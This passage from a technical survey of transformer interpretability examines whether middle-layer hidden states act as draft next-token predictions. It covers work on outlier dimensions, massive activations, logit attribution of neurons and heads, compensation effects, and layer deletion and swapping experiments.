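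Hidden states still commonly grow with depth in recent models. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes norms that increase by orders of magnitude and reviews several designs that restrain them. Some rescale each block's input or output, while others replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones or with a learned combination of earlier layers. The paper's own design instead let the stream's variance grow to between 4 and 100 times that of an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters, and still achieved a lower loss than the designs it was compared with. Since models can predict text well with either a restrained or an enlarged stream, the size of a middle hidden state is weak evidence of whether it is a draft prediction.

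Srivastava and Kanan also examined the learned scale $\gamma$ in the normalisation layers of 16 pre-trained models from nine families. These weights set how strongly each layer reads each entry of the stream, and both their size and direction change with depth. About 99% of the entries follow the same rising trajectory, so most of the change is a common rescaling that does not change the code. The change in direction comes from the remaining 1%.

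### A few very large entries

A small number of entries also dominates many measurements of the hidden states themselves. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call them rogue dimensions. They took pairs of random tokens from Wikipedia and calculated the average cosine between their hidden states in four models. The cosine is a sum with one term per entry,

$$\cos(a, b) = \sum_i \frac{a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

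so they could work out how much each entry contributed.

In the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, the average cosine between the hidden states of unrelated tokens was 0.885. Three of the 768 entries accounted for 97% of that average. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed these three entries, the cosines between the shortened vectors explained only 23% of the variance in the original cosines. A high cosine between two of GPT-2's hidden states may therefore mean only that both have the same few large entries. Such entries can also give the first principal component a large share of the variance.

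To test whether the model relies on these entries, they set each entry to zero in turn in the last four layers and measured the change in the output with the KL divergence. The entries that dominated the cosine did not have a correspondingly large effect on the output. These entries correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. Standardising each entry, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, gives all entries equal weight. After this correction, cosines matched human judgements of word similarity better, and the later layers no longer seemed to represent words badly.

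A direction's share of the variance can therefore overstate its effect on the model's output. Suppose a hidden state has one entry with a variance of 99 that no later component reads, and another with a variance of 1 that determines which of two tokens the model predicts. PCA attributes 99% of the variance to the first entry, but changing that entry has no effect on the output.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies entries that are instead enormous at only a few positions. In LLaMA2-7B, these are two fixed entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. Based on the paper's figures, four numbers out of roughly 40,000 account for more than 95% of the total squared size of all the hidden states in a short sentence. A PCA that mixed these positions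 with ordinary ones would mostly reflect these entries.

At a given position, the values of these entries barely vary between texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the four values with their averages over other texts, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. Setting them to zero made the perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five question sets from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of ordinary entries to zero did no harm.

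At these few positions, the content part of the strong claim looks false, because the middle hidden state consists mostly of a constant that later layers need but that predicts nothing. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces such entries through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks (a block is the attention or MLP part of a layer) create them, the middle blocks add updates that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller in those entries, and a few blocks near the end cancel them with values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 creates them and block 62 cancels them. The hidden states at these positions therefore stay nearly constant through most of the model, then change drastically just before the output.

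Massive activations appear even when a single vector doesn't have to serve as both working memory and output. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a model with a separate, protected channel used only for decoding its answer, and the massive activations came back in whichever representation the model decoded from. The output evidently contains more than a prediction even when it is kept apart from working memory.

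Some later work starts by separating variance from prediction. *content based privilege transformer residual streams*, a post by an independent researcher, splits each hidden state into a component along the prediction, a component along the directions of greatest variance at right angles to the prediction, and a remainder. Researchers have also used the Jacobian lens to estimate how much of the variance lies along directions for words the model could say.

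### How the code drifts

Geometry is more useful for the format part, because layers that share a code should have hidden states that vary in similar ways. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of all pairs of layers in Pythia 12B. For two matrices $A$ and $B$, they used

$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert},$$

where $\langle A, B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. It is a cosine between matrices, so a uniform growth in size doesn't affect it.

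At first, the comparison mostly reflected two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from then on. After removing them, Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance drifted smoothly, with layers less alike the further apart they were, but often changed sharply at the final layer. The earlier argument from residual connections and weight decay predicts the smooth drift but not the sharp change.

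However, covariance alone can't show whether the code changes between layers. If a layer flipped the sign of every entry, as in the earlier detour example, the covariance would stay the same but the decoded ranking would reverse. A layer could also add a large, variable component that the unembedding matrix ignores, which would change the covariance but not the decoded tokens. Covariance drift makes a change of code likely, and the tuned lens's transfer penalties, which rise as covariances diverge, confirm it more directly.

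### From the present token to the next

*Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden state at each layer with the same two tokens, the one the model has just read and the one that follows. The study used Gemma-2-2B, which has a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding. It applied the logit lens at each layer for 1,000 Wikipedia sequences and recorded how often either token appeared among the top five.

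In an example from an article about the Fourier transform, the decoded tokens mostly matched the input up to layer 6. From there to about layer 17, many were fragments of computer code or other words unrelated to the text. From layer 21 to the last layer, 26, they matched the next word or were plausible alternatives to it. For example, the state at "chord" decoded to "into". The state at "musical" still decoded to "musical" at layer 20 and then switched to "instrument". On average, the shift from input to output came at around layer 17, but the layer varied by token.

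Unlike in GPT-2, hidden states in Gemma-2-2B start to resemble the next token more than the current one only after more than half the layers. This is further evidence against the format part for the middle layers, but not against the weak claim.

Lys and colleagues also measured the change without a cut-off at five tokens. With $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$ as the vectors of the present and next token, they calculated how far the hidden state lies along the line between them:

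$$\frac{(h - e_{\text{in}}) \cdot (e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}})}{\lVert e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2}.$$

The result is 0 at the present token and 1 at the next. It also moved from the input side to the output side in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, at different depths. The middle of this scale is ambiguous, though. If the two token vectors have equal length, a hidden state at right angles to both scores 0.5, the same as one halfway between them. A smooth rise from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't show that the state gradually exchanges one token for the other, since it could represent something else for several layers in between.

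Their last experiment tested whether what remains of the input hurts performance. They trained small GPT-2-style models in which a layer could shrink the hidden state before adding its update, $h_{l+1} = \alpha h_l + u_{l+1}$. Models that learned where to do this scored higher than the ordinary model on all four benchmarks, but by less than one point each. During training, the shrinking concentrated almost entirely on the last layer, which has no later layer to use the old content.

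## What individual heads and neurons write

If the residual stream accumulates the output, each update should raise some logits and lower others in a way that makes sense for the text. Researchers have checked this for single attention heads and single neurons. Many do this, mainly in the upper layers. Others undo earlier updates, change only the model's confidence, or matter because a later component uses their output.

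### Attributing a logit to one component

Every logit is a sum with one term per component, divided by the scale $\sigma(h_L)$ of the last hidden state. Direct logit attribution picks out a single term. If a component writes the update $u$, its contribution to the logit of token $i$ is

$$a_i(u) = \frac{\tilde w_i \cdot u}{\sigma(h_L)},$$

where $\tilde w_i$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, with the linear parts of the normalisation folded in. The researcher runs the model once, records $u$ and $\sigma(h_L)$, and uses that same scale for every component, so the contributions add up to the actual logit, constants aside. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, applies the RMSNorm version to the attention and MLP updates of each layer.

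A contribution to one logit can mislead, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An update that adds 3 to every logit, including the one for "is", leaves the prediction unchanged. Measuring the contribution to the difference between two logits, such as "is" minus "are", avoids this problem.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the method measures only a component's direct effect on the output, not its indirect effect through later layers.

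### Neurons that promote words

Each neuron in an MLP has two weight vectors, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The neuron's activation $m$ depends on how well the normalised hidden state matches $k$, and the neuron adds $m\,v$ to the residual stream. Because $v$ is the same for every text, a researcher only needs to decode it once.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, decoded the value vectors of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each neuron, they found the training passage that activated it most and checked whether the next token was the top token of the decoded value vector. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. One neuron in layer 15 decoded to "each", which was the next word in 68% of the 50 passages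 that activated it most. One of those passages was about bees and wasps that "resemble each" other.

A rate of 3.5% is low, but the criterion is strict and the MLP update combines many neurons. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the whole update was not the top token of any single neuron.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked the looser question of whether a neuron's top 30 tokens have something in common. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four of the tokens, for ten random neurons per layer in each of the Wikipedia model and the smallest GPT-2. The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted a pattern.

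| Decoded vector | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vector of one neuron | 55% | 37% |
| Random vector with the same mean and spread | 23% | 16% |
| Whole MLP update | 39% | 46% |
| Whole MLP update, without patterns of very common words and punctuation | 20% | 12% |

The patterns included drinks ("coffee", "tea", "soda") and relative pronouns ("which", "whose", "whom"). They appeared at every depth, covering 40–70% of the tokens in each layer of the Wikipedia model and 20–65% in GPT-2. The 2020 experiment had found almost no agreement in the lower layers, but the two results are compatible because a neuron can promote words on a theme without predicting the next token. A neuron in layer 3 might promote drink words because the text is about a café, even if the next token is "the". The annotators saw only the lists of tokens, so they couldn't judge whether the words fitted the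 passages. Their result shows that many value vectors line up with groups of related rows of the unembedding matrix. This gives some support to the format part of the strong claim, though the figures for random vectors show how easily people find patterns in noise.

Later work has continued to analyze individual neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares value vectors with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's internal vectors into readable directions.

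### Promotion and elimination

Leaving normalisation aside, adding $m\,v$ to the hidden state multiplies a token's probability by $e^{m\,w_i \cdot v}$ before softmax rescales the total to one. A score $m\,w_i \cdot v$ of 0.7 about doubles the token's weight, and a score of −0.7 about halves it. Geva and colleagues used these scores to test whether MLPs mainly raise the winning token's score or lower its rivals' scores. They ran a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 Wikipedia examples and examined the ten neurons in each layer with the largest updates by vector norm.

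When the model's final choice rose to the top of the decoded ranking and stayed there, its mean score from those neurons was 1.3 and its highest was 8.5. When a token lost the top place, its mean score was 0.1. The first result partly reflects how the experiment selected cases, since it chose ones in which the token rose. The second is more informative because it suggests that MLPs rarely push the displaced token down and that other tokens overtake it instead. However, the experiment compared these scores with scores from random neurons, not with the scores of other tokens. If the same neurons add 1 to a typical token's logit, a token that gains only 0.1 has been pushed down relative to the others.

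In the 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues had instead found that when an MLP changed the top token, the new one was rarely the token that the MLP's own output scored highest. They conjectured that the MLP suppresses the leading token. Both papers may be partly right. In the last two layers of the 24-layer GPT-2, some neurons strongly lower the leading token's score. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) likewise found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the model's most likely token.

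An intervention supports the decoded meanings. Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 neurons that decoded to words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, as expected from the decoded words, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Later layers also received the altered hidden states, so the experiment doesn't isolate the neurons' direct effect on the output.

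In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how neurons' role changes with depth in a 12-layer GPT-2-style model. He listed the largest direct contributors to each of 1.5 million predictions and counted the components that appeared at least 20 times. Only 1–2% of the neurons in the first layers met this threshold, but the share reached a quarter by layer 6, half by layer 8 and 95% in the last layer. Each component usually promoted a grammatical group, such as negated auxiliaries or first names, and rarely a single token. This is stronger evidence than the annotated lists because it uses the neurons' activations during actual predictions. However, the trend with depth is partly an artefact, because direct attribution leaves out the effects an early neuron has through later layers.

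### Attention heads and weight matrices

The same decoding works on attention heads. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the heads' output matrices into fixed directions and finds that some of them consistently raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. Directions related to gender, for example, respond differently to masculine and feminine contexts.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that fills in Sudoku grids, and its results from attribution and removal agree. Attribution showed that some heads in the middle layers lower the logits of digits already present in their part of the grid. When the researchers replaced one head's output with its average, the logits of the targeted digits shifted by 1.43, while those of control digits shifted by −0.17. These updates can be read as contributions to the output even though they rule answers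 out.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the idea to all of a model's weights. If $E$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into vocabulary scores and $E'$ is a matrix with $EE' = I$, then any weight matrix $A$ that works on hidden states satisfies

$$A = (AE)E'.$$

We can therefore rewrite a head's matrix as a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token, where each entry gives the effect of reading one token on the logit of another. This identity holds for any weights, even random ones, so it isn't evidence that a model works with tokens internally. Dar and colleagues also leave out LayerNorm and biases, and assume that hidden states at every layer can be read this way.

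As evidence, they used this rewriting to translate the weights of a model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, by way of the shared vocabulary, for a second model that had only been pre-trained. In 30% of cases, the combined model reached 70% accuracy with no further training. That would be very unlikely if the vocabulary coordinates had nothing to do with the computation, but the method did not reach that accuracy in the other 70% of cases.

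Attribution can also extend back to the input. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from the positions it attends to, so its contribution to a logit can be split by position. But by the middle layers, each position also carries information from other words. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) tracks this mixing from layer to layer to assign each logit contribution to input tokens. In one example, the smallest GPT-2 has to choose the right verb form after a long subject, and the method gives most of the relevant credit to "report", the noun that determines the verb form. This explanation agrees with grammar, but the method starts from each component's direct contribution, so it can be wrong where direct attribution is wrong.

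### When a later head deletes the update

Suppose a head in layer 2 adds 5 to a token's logit, a head in layer 6 subtracts 5, and everything else adds 3. Attribution assigns the two heads large contributions, +5 and −5, though they sum to zero. Between layers 2 and 6, the logit lens overstates the token's odds by a factor of about 148. Whether the first head matters for the token depends on how the second head computes its update.

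| | Layer 2 head | Layer 6 head | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | +5 | −5 | +3 | 3 |
| First head removed; second head deletes only what it finds | 0 | 0 | +3 | 3 |
| First head removed; second head writes −5 regardless | 0 | −5 | +3 | −2 |

Attribution gives the same figures for the second and third rows, but the heads are doing different things. In the second row, the +5 comes from something the first head writes to the residual stream for layers 3 to 5 to use, rather than to affect the output directly. The second head then removes it. In the third row, the heads push the output in opposite directions.

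*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a 4-layer model in which later heads delete an early head's output. The researchers measured how much of the early head's output $b$ remained in a later hidden state $a$ with the ratio $a \cdot b / \lVert b\rVert^2$, which is 1 if all of it remains and 0 if none does. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to $b$. When the researchers hid the early head's output from those six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the deletion depended on reading that output.

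Attribution gave the early head and the deleting heads opposing contributions, with a correlation of −0.70. Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts that exploit this. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and attribution gives the early head part of the credit for preferring it to "top". But the credit barely changed when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, so the head can't have been using the sentence to choose "bottom". The same replacement greatly changed the credit for four other high-scoring heads. The researchers chose the prompts to mislead, and the prompts concern one head in a very small model, so they show that such errors happen but not that they are common.

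Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, suggest that partial deletion is widespread in larger models. They measured the cosine between the updates of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, it averaged about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the stack. Updates from layers further apart were roughly at right angles or pointed in similar directions. The pattern is learned, since in OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through training and present by 21%. When they changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

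If two updates have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first. This removal accounts for only 4% of the second update's squared length, so the rest can add new content. Patrawala and colleagues interpret the pattern as each layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. A less natural explanation is that layers delete messages that have already been used, since immediate deletion would let only one layer read them.

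GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern, which matters because much of the early evidence for the accumulation picture came from GPT-2. In the five other families, an attribution to a single lower or middle layer is more likely to count content that the next layer partly removes.

### Heads that suppress a copy

Some components lower a logit because an earlier layer has raised it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head that does this when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text. The head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit, which reduces the model's tendency to repeat earlier words.

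The head's update fits the accumulation picture because it contributes directly to the output, with a negative sign. The head's behaviour also depends on which token the layers below it predict, so that prediction must be present in the hidden state in a form the head can read. This dependence is among the best evidence that some components respond to an early prediction, though it concerns a head near the end of the network and a special kind of token.

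Instructions can produce a similar effect. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, attention in layers 25 to 27 pushed away from a word more strongly when the prompt prohibited it. The MLPs' contributions changed by a larger amount.

Components dedicated to suppressing particular tokens may be rare. Oskin compared pairs of positions that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. The net contribution to the losing token's logit was still positive in at least 95% of pairs, so the winning token had usually just received more. Removing the eight components that most strongly opposed the losing token made it win in 8–26% of pairs, and those components opposed other tokens just as much. These results agree with Geva and colleagues' promotion result. They don't contradict copy suppression, because the pairs weren't chosen to contain a repeated word that the model had to avoid.

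### Neurons that change only confidence

Direct attribution holds the normalisation scale fixed, so it also misses updates that work by changing that scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons that make such updates, called entropy neurons, in GPT-2 and several other model families. They write mostly into directions of the hidden state that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, so they have almost no direct effect on any logit. But they increase $\sigma(h_L)$, which makes the model less confident while keeping the ranking of the tokens nearly the same.

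These neurons contribute to the output but don't write a readable distribution over tokens. A logit lens user would see confidence fall but couldn't trace the effect to any word. The same paper describes a second group, token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. Their updates do act on logits, but they reflect a general default and carry little information about the particular sentence.

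### Compensation after removal

Removing a component is an imperfect check on attribution, because the logit often falls by less than the component contributed. If a head contributes 5 to a logit, for example, removing it may lower the logit by less than 5. McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from language models and found that another layer compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to work without them.

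Oskin measured the shortfall in his 12-layer model, where removing the top 4, 16 or 64 contributors to a prediction lowered the logit by only 42–50% of the amount that attribution implied. Removal also changes the normalisation scale, so he recommends measuring the logit gap between the predicted token and the highest-scoring alternative instead of the raw logit. The two measures rarely differed on the direction of an effect in his model, but raw logits gave impossible results in the released GPT-2.

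A shortfall of about half has at least two explanations. Suppose a head adds 5 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 2.5. A later head may have been subtracting 2.5 and now subtracts nothing, or it may have been adding 1 as a backup and now adds 3.5. In the first case, the complete model was already cancelling half the contribution, while in the second, the full 5 reached the output. We can distinguish these cases only by checking the later head's update in the complete model. Copy suppression produces the first pattern because a head that suppresses a copy has less to suppress once the component promoting that copy is gone. It therefore looks like repair even if repair isn't its function.

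### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers can separate the two effects by patching, which means inserting values from one run of the model into another. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Run the model on two versions of a prompt and record the component's update in each.
2. In the second run, replace the update with the one from the first run and let all later layers recompute. The change in the output is the total effect.
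3. In another copy of the second run, leave the later layers alone and swap the updates only in the last hidden state, just before the final normalisation. The change is the direct effect.
4. Subtract the direct effect from the total. The remainder is the indirect effect.

For a pair of layers, *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) defines something similar. If layers $i$ and $j$ add $g_i(h)$ and $g_j(h)$ to a hidden state $h$, the part that exists only because they act together is

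$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h).$$

If this is zero, layer $j$ writes the same thing whether or not layer $i$ acted first, so layer $i$ has no indirect effect through layer $j$.

An update with a large indirect effect can decode to the wrong tokens. In the toy vocabulary, tokens A, B and C have the rows $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and there is no normalisation. An MLP writes $(2, 0)$, which decodes to A. A later head reads it, swaps the two entries, doubles them and adds the result, $(0, 4)$, to the stream. The stream then holds $(2, 4)$, so B has the highest logit. Under attribution, the MLP promotes A and the head promotes B, although the MLP's main effect was to make B the top token.

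*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) criticises this use of attribution. When a component acts mainly through others, decoding its update shows only a "side-effect", and the resulting interpretation is "illusory". The paper proposes applying the later head's matrix before the unembedding matrix, which in the example gives $(0, 4)$ and therefore B. It adds that many components influence where later heads attend, and that no decoding of their output can reveal this effect.

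Users of attribution have mostly responded by adding checks. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing varied prompts with different correct answers and combining attribution with patching. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks attention heads by their direct contributions. It describes what this approximation misses and adds a version based on the tuned lens to correct a bias affecting early heads. These checks are sensible, but a trained map such as the tuned lens shows only what later layers do to an update on average, not what they did in a particular case.

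Several results suggest that the indirect share is largest in the early layers. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) studies vectors that make a model perform a task when added to a hidden state. A vector added in an early layer raises the logits of the right labels only after later layers have rotated it towards those labels' rows of the unembedding matrix. A vector added in a later layer needs less rotation. Similarly, Oskin inserted new updates and found that those written before the second layer kept about a tenth of their original direction by the end of the network, while those written in the last third kept up to eight-tenths.

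Attribution therefore tends to give late layers too much credit. In Oskin's model, it assigned the upper half of the stack about twice the direct contribution of the lower half. Yet removing the top 16 components from the upper half changed 32% of predictions, barely more than the 29% for the lower half.

### Contributions and messages

Comparing the direct contribution with the effect of removal gives a rough way to classify an update.

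| Direct contribution | Effect of removing the component | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large, in the expected direction | Contribution to the output |
| Large | Small | Another component deletes the update or compensates for its loss |
| Small | Large, changing which token wins | Message to later components |
| Small | Confidence changes but the ranking doesn't | Contribution through the final normalisation |

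Many updates would fall under more than one heading. A neuron in layer 9 of 12 that promotes "dogs" adds directly to that token's logit and also changes the input to the three later layers.

The contributions mostly cancel. Across 18 models, Oskin found that the contributions against the predicted token add up to a median of seven times the net total. For a net logit of 10, some components would add about 80 and others would subtract about 70. In his 12-layer model, the components with the largest positive contributions together reach 90% of the net with a median of only 53 components out of 46,080, and Oskin concludes that the prediction depends on these few. But heavy cancellation makes this number small almost automatically. Opposing contributions in that model are 20 times the net, so the positive ones are 21 times the net, and any set of components that supplies about 4% of the positive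 total reaches 90% of the net.

His tests by removal and isolation are more convincing. They show that components that write the answer usually can't do so without messages from others that prepare their input. He kept a few components at one position and set all other neurons and attention outputs there to zero. Keeping the eight components with the largest direct contributions reproduced the model's token in only 7% of cases. A search that also restored components supplying inputs to the others found sets that worked, with a median size of eight.

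Middle-layer components exchange information that the unembedding matrix can't decode, which is a problem for the strong claim. Oskin compared what a middle-layer component writes with what a later component responds to. The correlation was −0.02, no better than chance, when he decoded the first with the unembedding matrix, but it rose to 0.28 when he expressed both in the later layer's own code.

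Some of what a layer writes may carry existing content forward and reorganise it, rather than act as a contribution or a message. Oskin fitted one fixed linear map per layer to predict the layer's update from the hidden state it received. The map accounted for a median of 74% of the update's size, or about 55% of its squared length, regardless of which token the model was about to predict. He regards this predictable part as upkeep, which would explain why neighbouring layers have similar codes while distant ones differ.

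Messages to later positions are harder to measure. Oskin removed nearly all components at one position, keeping either those behind its prediction or a random set of the same size. Predictions of the next 16 tokens worsened about equally in both cases, and he concludes that the rest of the model isn't mainly storing information for later tokens. But both versions removed the rest, so comparing them can't show what it supplied. The total damage is more relevant. Cross-entropy on those 16 tokens rose by 0.07–0.09, which is small but not zero for a single position in a long text.

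Contributions to the output are therefore concentrated in the upper layers, where most neurons promote or suppress recognisable groups of tokens. This fits the weak claim, and it fits the format part if that part is limited to those layers. In lower layers, a readable list of tokens is often only a by-product of information passed to later components, and the content part fails wherever those components depend on information that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

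## Skipping, removing and swapping layers

Decoding and attribution leave the model intact. A cruder test is to remove a whole layer and see how the output changes. If every layer refines a single estimate of the next token, removing one layer should make that estimate only slightly worse. Swapping two neighbouring layers should also do little harm, since each would improve whatever estimate it received. Stopping the model halfway should still give a usable answer, though a less refined one. If each layer instead depends on the finished output of the layer below, all three changes should ruin the prediction.

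### Small steps that lower the loss

Earlier researchers had used two experiments to argue for iterative inference in image classifiers. Belrose and colleagues repeated both on the language model Pythia 6.9B. In one, they computed the cosine between each layer's update and the gradient of the loss, which is negative when the update moves the hidden state towards a better prediction. Over roughly 16 million tokens, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer.

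The cosines were small, never exceeding 0.05 in magnitude. Chance would produce much smaller ones, because each comparison covered a whole text, in vectors of 8,388,608 entries. Only 5% of the cosines between random vectors of that length fell below −0.0006, and nearly all the observed ones did. Even a cosine of −0.05 means only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since the gradient depends on the actual next token, which isn't available to the model when it computes the update. The updates move slightly but consistently towards the right answer, but the result doesn't show what the rest of each update does.

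In the other experiment, they removed each of the 32 layers in turn by passing its input on unchanged. The model predicted very badly without its first layer, but removing any other single layer raised the loss by an amount barely visible on their plot. Veit and colleagues had found the same exception for the first layer in image networks.

### Deletion and swapping in eight models

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using text from a million-token collection. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Changes at the two ends of the stack caused most of the damage. A model without its first layer spread its probability thinly over the vocabulary. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though the GPT-2 models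 mostly kept their predictions.

Among the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting. A little algebra shows why this is informative. Suppose two neighbouring layers compute the updates $f$ and $g$ from whatever hidden state they receive. Let $\delta_{fg}$ be their interaction, as defined for pairs of layers in the previous section, and $\delta_{gf}$ the interaction in the reverse order. Normally the state after both layers is $h + f(h) + g(h) + \delta_{fg}$, so

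$$\text{normal} - \text{first layer deleted} = f(h) + \delta_{fg},$$

$$\text{normal} - \text{swapped} = \delta_{fg} - \delta_{gf}.$$

A deletion loses everything the layer would have added on its own. A swap keeps both layers' own additions and changes only the interactions. If swaps do less harm, the interactions between neighbouring middle layers are probably small compared with what each layer adds by itself. (They could also be large and cancel, but there is no obvious reason why they should.)

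Swapping also provides evidence about the format part of the strong claim. A swapped layer still does something useful with a hidden state from one layer too early or too late, so neighbouring layers must encode information in mostly the same way. The low transfer penalties between neighbouring tuned lenses agree with this, but both results support the format part only for neighbouring layers.

### Four proposed stages

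To explain why the middle layers are robust and the first and last layers are not, Lad and colleagues proposed that computation passes through four stages. They drew on measurements from 16 models, including some Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models.

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Early attention heads look mostly at nearby tokens |
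| Feature engineering | Builds features of meaning | A linear classifier for word sense does best in the middle layers, while the logit lens still gives spread-out distributions |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote specific tokens appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% of depth |
| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and unlikely tokens | Neurons that suppress specific tokens outnumber the promoting ones in the last layers |

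Only the last two stages resemble refining a draft prediction. Yet the models also tolerate removing layers from the feature stage, where the logit lens shows little progress towards a next token. Robustness to removal therefore isn't a reliable sign that a layer is refining a prediction, unless the draft at that depth is in a form that the logit lens can't decode.

A further experiment tested sharpening more directly by running each layer in a block of five twice, in the order 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on. Repeating a block in the upper half made the output more confident than repeating a lower one did. Higher confidence alone is weak evidence of sharpening, because adding the same contribution twice raises confidence even when the contribution is wrong. But models that repeated layers at 80–90% of depth also scored better on benchmarks, as we would expect if those layers improve the prediction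 they receive.

The stages describe average behavior over many tokens, and a single layer may carry out more than one stage. The version published in 2025, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, describes the stages as a hypothesis.

### What surviving a deletion can't show

A model can survive the loss of a layer for several reasons, and only one of them is refinement.

Redundancy is the simplest alternative explanation. Suppose ten layers each add 1 to the right token's lead over its nearest rival. Deleting one leaves a lead of 9, so the top token doesn't change. Each layer in this example contributes to the sum independently, so none has to receive a draft or respond to one. Later components may also compensate for the deleted layer, as in the Hydra effect. Or the layer may do something the test doesn't require, such as arithmetic when the test uses only encyclopedia text.

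Under refinement, later layers should respond to a missing step, but a researcher who looks at them one at a time might miss the response. Suppose each layer closes a tenth of the remaining distance to the final state. After a deletion, that distance is 11% larger at every later layer than it would have been, so each later update is also 11% larger. After fifteen layers, these small increases have restored about 79% of the missing step.

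If a model still works after layers are skipped, removed or swapped, that result is therefore compatible with the strong claim, the weak claim or neither. It does rule out a model in which every layer depends entirely on the one before. To tell the remaining possibilities apart, a researcher has to look at which tasks the model does worse on, how the later updates change and whether the output recovers.

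### Removing many layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers from open models. They chose each block by how similar the hidden states entering and leaving it were, then used a little further training to repair the damage. For some models, they could remove up to half the layers before performance on common question-answering tests fell much. They suggest that either training fails to make good use of the deeper layers or the shallow layers are critical for storing knowledge.

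The repair step limits what we can conclude about the original model. It can train the remaining layers to do things they didn't do before, including translating a middle state into the output code. The hidden state just below the removed block may have contained the information needed to answer, but it may not have been in a form the top layers could use without that training.

The losses also varied by task. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that the pruned models held up on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but not on mathematics. Other studies that skipped layers, swapped them or ran them in parallel also found that mathematics was the exception. If the deeper layers only refined a prediction that was already formed, the loss should be small on both kinds of task. Mathematics may suffer more because one wrong digit spoils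 a solution. It may also need steps that take place in those layers.

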